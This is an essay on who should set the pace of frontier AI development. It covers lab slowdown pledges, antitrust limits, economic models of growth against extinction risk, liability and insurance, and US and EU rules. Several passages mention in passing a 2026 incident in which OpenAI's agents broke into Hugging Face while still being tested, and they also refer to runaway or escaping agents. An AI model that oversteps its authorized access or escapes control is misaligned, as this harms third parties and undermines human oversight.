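Google moves fast even though Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote Alphabet's other shareholders, which suggests that outside shareholders are not the main cause of the hurry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have even firmer control of Meta and SpaceX, and neither has stopped training. But founders are owners too, with enormous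 fortunes in their companies' shares, so they may want the money themselves.

In its early years, OpenAI came closer to being a lab with no owner. As a charity, it had no shareholders pushing it to grow, yet in 2019 it took on investors to pay for more computing power. It most likely did this to stay among the leading labs, since it could have spent less if it had been content to follow. So its ambition to compete came before its shareholders, though it needed their money to act on that ambition at full scale.

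Chinese developers answer to different owners and a different government, and they also move quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that they released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026 and gave away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An effort to win users from American labs explains this more easily than a need for quick returns does. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the influence of owners from that of rivals, because many Chinese developers also have private investors. Frequent releases also don't prove that a lab is pushing the frontier, and Amodei puts the best Chinese models up to 6 to 12 months behind the American ones.

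OpenAI's behavior when it was clearly ahead is harder to interpret. If the model is right, a long lead should have made the company careful, and its testers did have more time in the GPT-4 period than by 2025, when several rivals had caught up. But Mira Murati complained about haste in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The sums at stake also grew in the same years as the competition, so either could explain the shorter tests.

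### Who pays for the race?

A defender of Roose can reply that pressure from owners and pressure from rivals belong together, since rivals can race only because investors pay them to. Amodei seems to accept part of this. Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI the "trap".

The reply is right about the scale of the race. Without outside money, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have trained frontier systems, and fewer teams usually means less danger in the model. But Alphabet can pay for its data centres largely out of its own earnings, and Meta has a profitable advertising business. If outside investors lost interest, the field would shrink to a few rich companies that would still be competing with one another.

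The right remedy also depends on whether the pressure comes from owners or rivals. Anthropic's trust and share classes protect it from its own investors, but they don't restrain the investors who finance OpenAI.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the labs published a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. IFP summarizes the letter in three claims: labs are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow it down is a good response.

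The signatories asked the US government to develop that option through international coordination, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Still, many of them presumably hold shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter is some evidence that equity doesn't determine what staff want. They also left the decision to a government, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 pressured their own board by threatening to resign.

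Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents might do once they were more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

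His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that this step binds only the company that makes the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors. A companion article, Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), describes this as the familiar tactic of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The tactic may be part of the explanation.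 But in the two-lab example, a lab that sincerely feared disaster would also ask for a rule that covered its rival, so the request alone doesn't reveal a lab's motive.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would defeat much of the purpose of slowing down, because a model that a lab never releases can still help build the next one, which is the danger Amodei put first.

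Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown and told the labs to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Meta's position might be one reason, since in the model a joint slowdown tends to keep the labs in their existing order, and Meta is not in front. But Musk endorsed the idea even though his lab isn't in front either, so a lab's position in the race doesn't explain every response.

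### What may rivals lawfully agree?

American competition law allows labs to cooperate on safety but probably not to agree privately on how fast they will develop AI. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. When a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits for competition against the harm.

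A pact between AI companies to slow down looks very much like an agreement to limit output, and a good motive is unlikely to make it legal under antitrust law. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

| What the labs might do | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Slow down independently | Low, because there is no agreement |
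| Admit outside evaluators | Low, because each lab can do it alone |
| Share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Fund safety research together and keep separate timetables | Moderate, with partial protection under an existing statute |
| Agree on limits to training or on release dates | High without government approval or a new law |

The third row is based on a 2014 statement by US authorities about sharing information on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates.

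Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, and said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

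Lehane is probably right about conversations on safety, and Amodei is probably right that limits on pace need more than conversations, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not be enough. Even a weak lawsuit gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of discussions of training limits, and the two labs in the example would need those discussions.

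### What has happened since September

No labs have announced a joint limit on training. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

The labs have made more progress on evaluators, but gaps remain. METR began assessing Anthropic after an agreement in October. In November it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the commitment but thought that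 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A contract that size gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Anthropic took its largest steps alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except in safety research.

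In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he wants legislation to impose such speed limits on every lab. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), attributed the gap partly to investor pressure. Competition from rivals is the better explanation. Anthropic's founders can outvote its investors, but a 90-day wait that bound only Anthropic could use up its whole lead, since Amodei says leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

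The six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a lab will slow down before an accident forces it to. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, though in September he had given the Hugging Face attack as a reason for pacing. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The delay can also be read less favorably. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month, which it said was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Critics suspect the company was simply behind schedule. Like any pause in training, the delay may also cost little at first. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price proves little, especially since investors already knew about part of the delay, but it gives no sign that shareholders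 were trying to punish caution.

### Amodei's vow and the prospectus

On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times). He did not make this conditional on what other labs did.

By contrast, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally but leave any further pacing to the industry as a whole, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development.

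The vow and the prospectus can be reconciled. As a minimum, Anthropic vows not to train or release a model it believes to be unsafe. The prospectus concerns how much more it will slow down beyond that minimum, where it waits for its rivals. Lawyers also use a prospectus to list whatever might go wrong, because investors can sue over omissions. The steps announced in November show that Anthropic will do somewhat more alone than thezvi's summary suggests.

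But this makes the vow much weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic decides for itself how much confidence is enough, and a company that expects to lose if it falls behind will be tempted to feel confident sooner. Amodei's position on self-improving AI is also strained. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, while his company tells investors that its future depends on moving a long way in that direction. The two differ in how much humans still understand and control, which is hard to measure and easy to give up gradually.

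The vow is most believable as a promise about shareholders, because the founders have the votes to keep it. But "business pressure" also includes the fear of losing to OpenAI or Google, and the founders' votes don't protect Anthropic from that. That fear was probably one reason Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause training. Amodei says he will extend the current delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January. That decision will be a better test of the vow if a competitor has released a clearly better model by then.

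## Should markets set the pace?

Markets set the pace of AI well when a lab's customers bear the consequences of its mistakes, but badly when other people do. Those who defend letting markets set the pace mostly have ordinary products in mind, while those who want to slow down mostly fear disasters that would harm everyone, so the two sides are often arguing about different cases.

Roose's column was about whether money would control the labs, not whether it should. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks it should. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which profits when the AI companies it backs do well, but his arguments don't depend on that financial interest.

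### The case for speed

Andreessen (2023) pointed out in *Why AI Will Save the World* that human intelligence has raised living standards enormously, and argued that AI would add to that intelligence. He expected a tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and doctor, faster economic growth and new medicines. If AI were delayed, some patients, though nobody could say which, would therefore die before researchers found the treatment they needed. That October, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) quoted that line and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine. Few people did, but slowing frontier AI could still delay some cures, because general-purpose models may also speed up medical research.

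Andreessen also argued that competition spreads the benefits. The owner of a new technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible, which pushes prices down. His example was Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to develop cheaper cars. He thought customers would get most of the value of AI in the same way, if big labs, start-ups and open-source developers could all build as fast as they liked.

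Andreessen was just as concerned about who decides. He described the people who wanted to control what AI may say as a "small and isolated coterie" whose ideology most of the world does not share. The same objection applies to people who want to control its pace, since nobody elected them either. He also complained that they had no testable hypothesis and could not explain how anyone would know when AI was becoming dangerous. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) concluded that the free market should decide AI's future.

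Andreessen argued against regulation using an old idea from economics called "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because it shut down their legal competitors. He thought the Baptists of AI were the people sincerely worried about it, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that only large companies could afford to follow. He believed the bootleggers usually win. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), another a16z essay, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the big banks. More than 1,000 community banks have closed since then, while the biggest banks have grown.

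This example is weaker than it looks, because small American banks had been disappearing for decades before the act. But McCune is right that a fixed cost of compliance hurts a five-person company more than a large one. He wanted governments to presume that new technology is legal unless someone clearly shows that it is dangerous, and to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it.

Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down drew the same suspicions. The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, called it self-serving because "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown would protect the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*.

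*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Townhall, 2026) quotes at length a post by Sacks, who was the White House's lead adviser on AI until March. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, arguing that the labs didn't need anyone's permission and that slowing down was in their interest. A damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits, and customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he thought, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. On this view, market pressure doesn't always favor maximum speed, and labs will slow down when haste hurts their business.

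Sacks's post raises two problems for the rest of the market case. He described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's hope that competition would spread power widely. Two rivals can compete on price and speed and still leave most of the important decisions to a handful of executives. Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", while dismissing their request for relief from antitrust law. If he meant a pact between them, Holland & Knight's lawyers consider that sort of agreement highly risky without government approval.

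### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones put the trade-off between growth and danger into a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Society can use a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While it does, incomes grow quickly, but there is a constant risk that the AI kills everyone. The model has four main variables:

- g is the yearly growth in consumption while society uses the AI.
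- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
- T is the number of years for which society uses the AI.
- γ (gamma) measures how fast extra income loses its value to people.

When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. In the United States these are about $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a risk of death δ, an expected loss of δ times this ratio. Society should therefore continue while the ratio is below g/δ. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less, so society should eventually stop developing AI.

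Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. Society should then use the AI until the ratio rises from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, the ratio increases with the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

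| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of use (T) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he found the one-in-three gamble surprising. But the result is sensitive to the assumed risk, δ. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them.

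Even infinite income would not justify a large gamble if γ is 2. On Jones's figures, a year of life is worth 6 units of wellbeing at today's income and 7 at infinite income, so a risk of up to one in seven would be acceptable if income otherwise stood still. In a fuller version of the model, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year provides half of the gain anyway, and the acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent.

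Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent and cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. With γ at 2, the one-time risk of extinction that society should accept rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. So Andreessen's argument about cures is much stronger than his argument about prosperity, at least for people who already live comfortably. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra income and should be more willing to gamble for it. That partly supports the complaint that rich, cautious people have no right to decide for everyone, though rich investors are no more representative.

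The model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and would accept less risk than the model implies. Jones also leaves out waiting while researchers make AI safer, the option that matters most for pace. He acknowledges that waiting might be best until the risk can fall no further.

A rough calculation from his figures suggests that delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. This assumes AI would cut the yearly death rate by half a percentage point, so one person in 200 would die because of the delay. Including the lost income barely changes this threshold when γ is 2.

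Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's safety committee, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent within three years. If he is right, and if such a loss would kill everyone, a year's delay would only have to remove about a thirtieth of the danger to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the whole risk below half a percent would never wait a year, and neither would someone who thinks the risk is high but that waiting would not reduce it. Most of the disagreement about pace is therefore about how large the risk is and whether delay reduces it.

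Andreessen thinks the risk of AI choosing to kill people is close to zero. He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. This was the weakest part of his essay even in 2023. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy, doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone either, but he complained that Andreessen had answered the question mostly by calling worried people a cult. The argument has become harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents pursued a goal without being alive.

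### Harm to people outside the sale

Jones imagines a planner who takes everyone's death into account, but a company counts mainly its own losses. Andreessen's manifesto, which a16z published, begins its case for markets with a willing buyer and a willing seller, who trade only if both benefit. But a sale can harm people who are neither buyer nor seller. Economists call this harm an externality, and a company that doesn't pay for it will usually do too little to prevent it.

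Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. A $50 billion safeguard would remove the risk. Society should want the lab to buy it, because it prevents an expected loss of $100 billion. But even if every victim sues and wins, the lab can lose no more than its own value, and the law protects its shareholders' other wealth. The lab's expected loss is therefore 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so skipping the safeguard leaves it an expected $40 billion better off.

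Advocates of market pacing have a good answer to this, though they seldom put it this way. If customers capture most of the value of AI, as Andreessen believes, then the benefits also go largely to people other than the lab. Suppose the safeguard also delays services worth $60 billion to customers beyond what they pay. It would then cost society $110 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss, and the lab would be right to skip it. So an externality doesn't always justify more caution. But the lab would skip the safeguard even without the loss to customers, so its decision doesn't show whether speed was worth the risk.

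### What liability and insurance can correct

Lawsuits can make a lab pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders. They work best when the victims know who harmed them, can prove it, and claim less than the company is worth. If a lab's agent breaks into a business and destroys its records, the business can sue, which gives the lab a financial reason to prevent further break-ins.

Liability is weaker when a criminal uses a model to attack someone, because the lab can blame the criminal. It is weaker still if the model's weights are public and anyone can remove its safeguards. It can also come late, as it did in Meta's settlement over harm to children, or not at all, if an AI disaster kills everyone.

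People who want courts to police AI instead of regulators therefore need strong liability law, but not all of them support it. McCune says that existing law already covers AI, yet one of his objections to SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed, was its "expansive liability". He feared that some versions would have applied to hobbyists and research labs as well as large companies. That is a reasonable objection to those versions, but not to holding the largest labs fully responsible. Sacks is more consistent, since he relies on product liability and objects to a government approval process that would override it. His worry is fair, because a lab might use official approval as a defence when its victims sue.

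Insurance could in principle make a lab take account of damage larger than its own value. In the example above, an insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would need to charge a premium of at least $100 billion, but could charge far less if the lab installed the $50 billion safeguard. The lab would then save money by installing it. An insurer could also inspect the lab's systems before agreeing to cover it.

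But a lab has little reason to insure against damage it would never have to pay for, so a government would have to make the insurance compulsory. No insurer could pay $10 trillion anyway. Insurers set premiums from past losses, and a disaster that has never happened provides no losses to use. They also need most of their customers to avoid accidents at the same time, whereas a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of businesses in a day. Insurance is better suited to smaller accidents that happen often enough for insurers to set premiums, such as break-ins by runaway agents.

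### Do customers pay for safety?

Customers pay for reliability, which may be one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. There is much less evidence that customers pay to protect strangers.

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether customers punish AI companies for safety failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their agents, but their revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter. Most customers were not the victims, and they evidently kept buying. The test was rough because both companies might have grown faster without the incidents, and buyers had few suppliers with better records to choose from.

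In his reply to Amodei, Altman also argued that development should go slower than it could because safety cases, monitoring and other safeguards have high costs, Asianet Newsable reported. If customers reliably paid extra for these safeguards, a lab could recover the money and would have less reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs.

Sometimes the people who use a product aren't the ones who pay for it. In *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, a column from early 2023 that Portside reprinted, Ezra Klein asked why companies had rushed chatbots into search engines first. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told him that the systems were badly suited to search because they were essentially trained to make up things that look like facts. But the companies made the most money from search advertising. Klein worried that chatbots would use personal data to manipulate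 people on behalf of advertisers, and said he would feel better about an assistant that charged him a monthly fee.

Much of the industry has since moved towards the kind of business Klein preferred. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from usage fees. Paying customers have more power than people who use a free service, so the market has eased part of his worry about manipulation. It has done little for people who aren't customers, such as the owners of a system that an AI agent attacks.

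### Is the profit motive itself the danger?

Some critics think better lawsuits or more demanding customers would not address the main problem, which is that companies build AI to make money. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Klein that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism and how it will use technology against people. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar argument in a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, which he summarised in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. He observed that most AI spending goes towards making it more capable, autonomous and profitable. In his view, an obedient machine that could do any job would be capitalists' ideal worker, since it would need no wages and could not join a union.

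Lovely's friends on the left like to say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He finds the comparison apt because a company that pursues profit at the expense of everything else resembles the machine that safety researchers fear, and both do more damage as they become more capable. He also doubts that anyone could easily switch off a dangerous AI once it had become the most valuable thing in existence. He thinks the important divide is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human.

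Andreessen replies that profit and human benefit usually go together, because even a greedy company has to sell people something they want, and it grows richest by selling to everyone. Even if machines replaced all existing labour, he expects prices to fall almost to zero and new industries to create new jobs. His argument is convincing for phones and cars, which became cheap and spread widely, but less so for a machine that can do every job, because low prices help only people who still have an income. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis placed the burden of proof on "the defender of stasis", arguing that free-market growth creates a wealthier world with less suffering. That is hard to dispute as an account of the past, but for most of history growth didn't carry a serious risk of extinction, so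 its record can't settle how much of that risk to accept now.

Chiang's remark also explains too little, because a government or a charity could lose control of a powerful AI as easily as a company could. OpenAI was a charity when it set out to build one. Lovely's comparison has limits too, because a company consists of people who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and a court can break it up. The profit motive is better seen as a reason labs hurry and take risks with other people's safety than as the source of every danger from AI.

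Klein came close to this conclusion when he suggested that fears about capitalism are mostly fears about "our inability to regulate capitalism". He pointed out that aeroplanes rarely crash and food is rarely contaminated, though companies sell both for profit. McCune used aviation to make the opposite case, blaming a patchwork of state and federal rules for slowing American airlines in the 1920s and 1930s. But he added that Congress centralised regulation in 1938, and that the delay in coherent oversight had held back the industry's growth and safety.

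## Should governments set the pace, and can they?

Governments have a better claim than labs to set the pace of AI, because only a government can bind every lab in its territory. The American government showed in 2026 that it could hold back a finished model. But it had no published rule for when to do so, and Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI by December.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued for outside control in The Economist in May 2024. Business Insider reported that they stood by the dismissal and argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. They cited OpenAI, whose founders had tried unusually hard to protect the mission from investors. If self-governance could not withstand the profit motive there, they argued, it was unlikely to do so at an ordinary company. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had reached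 the same conclusion within two weeks of the firing, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. They wrote that anyone who wanted to slow AI down would have to use "top-down government regulation".

The failure of self-governance doesn't show that governments would do better. Toner and McCauley recognized this problem and warned policymakers to stay independent of the leading companies and to avoid rules that would protect those companies from new competitors.

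### When is it worth waiting?

A government that slows AI down delays some of its benefits, so it needs a reason to think the delay will do more good than harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, offered one based on irreversible harm. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm pupils.

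A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain each year exceeds μ × λ × η × L:

- μ (mu) is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all.
- λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which it would arrive.
- η (eta) is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
- L is the loss to a sector that is stuck, which includes the damage and the output of the old technology that it gave up.

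Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and there is less reason to wait. The safest sectors should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last.

An invented example shows how long the wait can be. Suppose the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old one, and a disaster would cause yearly damage worth twice its output. There is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year, and society discounts the future at 5 percent. The table shows what the model's rule gives for these numbers.

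| Chance of being unable to switch back | Wait if the new technology improves 3% a year | Wait if it improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 10% | None | About 2 years |
| 50% | About 9 years | About 12 years |

If the sector can always switch back, it should adopt at once, whatever the damage. More surprisingly, the last column shows that faster progress is a reason to wait longer. More capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

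In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban on using it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The result depends heavily on how society learns about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discover whether the technology is harmful at the same speed however much they use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals harms sooner. Each assumption fits some cases. Nobody could have learned how chatbots affect pupils without putting chatbots in schools, but OpenAI learned that its agents would break into Hugging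 Face while it was still testing them.

The model also has little bearing on training. In it, the technology keeps improving while society waits to use it, so the argument supports gradual release more than slower development. Gradual release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not yet selling the agents involved.

### A speed limit for every lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs from the point where AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A larger share brings the reward sooner and improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. When making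 this choice, each lab counts only its own third of that loss.

Under a common rule, the labs finish together, so speed no longer affects who wins, and the rule takes the whole loss into account. Racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that best serves the labs' joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent.

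Gan borrows the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs the model at 25 percent. The common rule leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the labs. Most importantly, the model assumes that knowledge about safety accumulates month by month, and that it would do so at half the normal rate even without dedicated computing power. Without that learning, delay would only lengthen the time people live with dangerous models. Delay would help much less if researchers need more capable models to learn anything useful, as Amodei thought in 2023.

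Gan's formula also shows how hard such a rule would be to enforce. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so to take 69 months a lab would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing to about 0.06 percent. A lab that secretly used 1 percent would finish in about 46 months, nearly two years before its honest rivals (both figures are calculated from the formula). Inspectors would need to detect a very small diversion of chips. The milder limits that Amodei proposes, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, would be far easier to check.

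### What can present rules do about pace?

Most rules now in force or about to take effect require labs to disclose what they are doing. The table covers the main rules and the bills in Congress that would go further.

| Rule | Status | Can it delay or stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it requires published safety policies and reports of serious incidents |
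| California's SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | No, private bodies would certify labs that volunteered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires safety policies and incident reports |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No, it provides for controls and audits |
| US export controls | Used on two models in June 2026 | Yes, in effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, in an emergency |
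| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned bill | Yes, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Yes, it would pause advanced development until a new agency existed |

The EU has the strongest of these powers on paper, but they apply only to the European market. A lab that lost its European customers could keep training the same model in Texas.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it includes no penalties and does not address speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from hurrying. Audits might push labs to do more safety work, but in his model even a fivefold increase at every lab, to 25 percent of computing power, only lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6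 percent.

The export controls had a more immediate effect. In June 2026 the government used them to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and worked with the company to strengthen security before making the models available, according to Fortune (2026). No shareholder or trustee is known to have restricted a frontier model as much. But export law is meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for Americans. In August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with several labs and declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

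The FRONTIER Act would give such decisions a proper legal basis. The commerce secretary could suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover even models that a lab never releases. But the risk must be "imminent", which might include agents that are already escaping but would hardly justify a routine waiting period for every new model.

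The bill's future is uncertain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there, and the president can veto whatever passes.

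Much of the argument is about whether a federal law should replace state laws. The danger for the pace of AI is that a weak federal law could override stronger state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would let states keep laws that are more protective.

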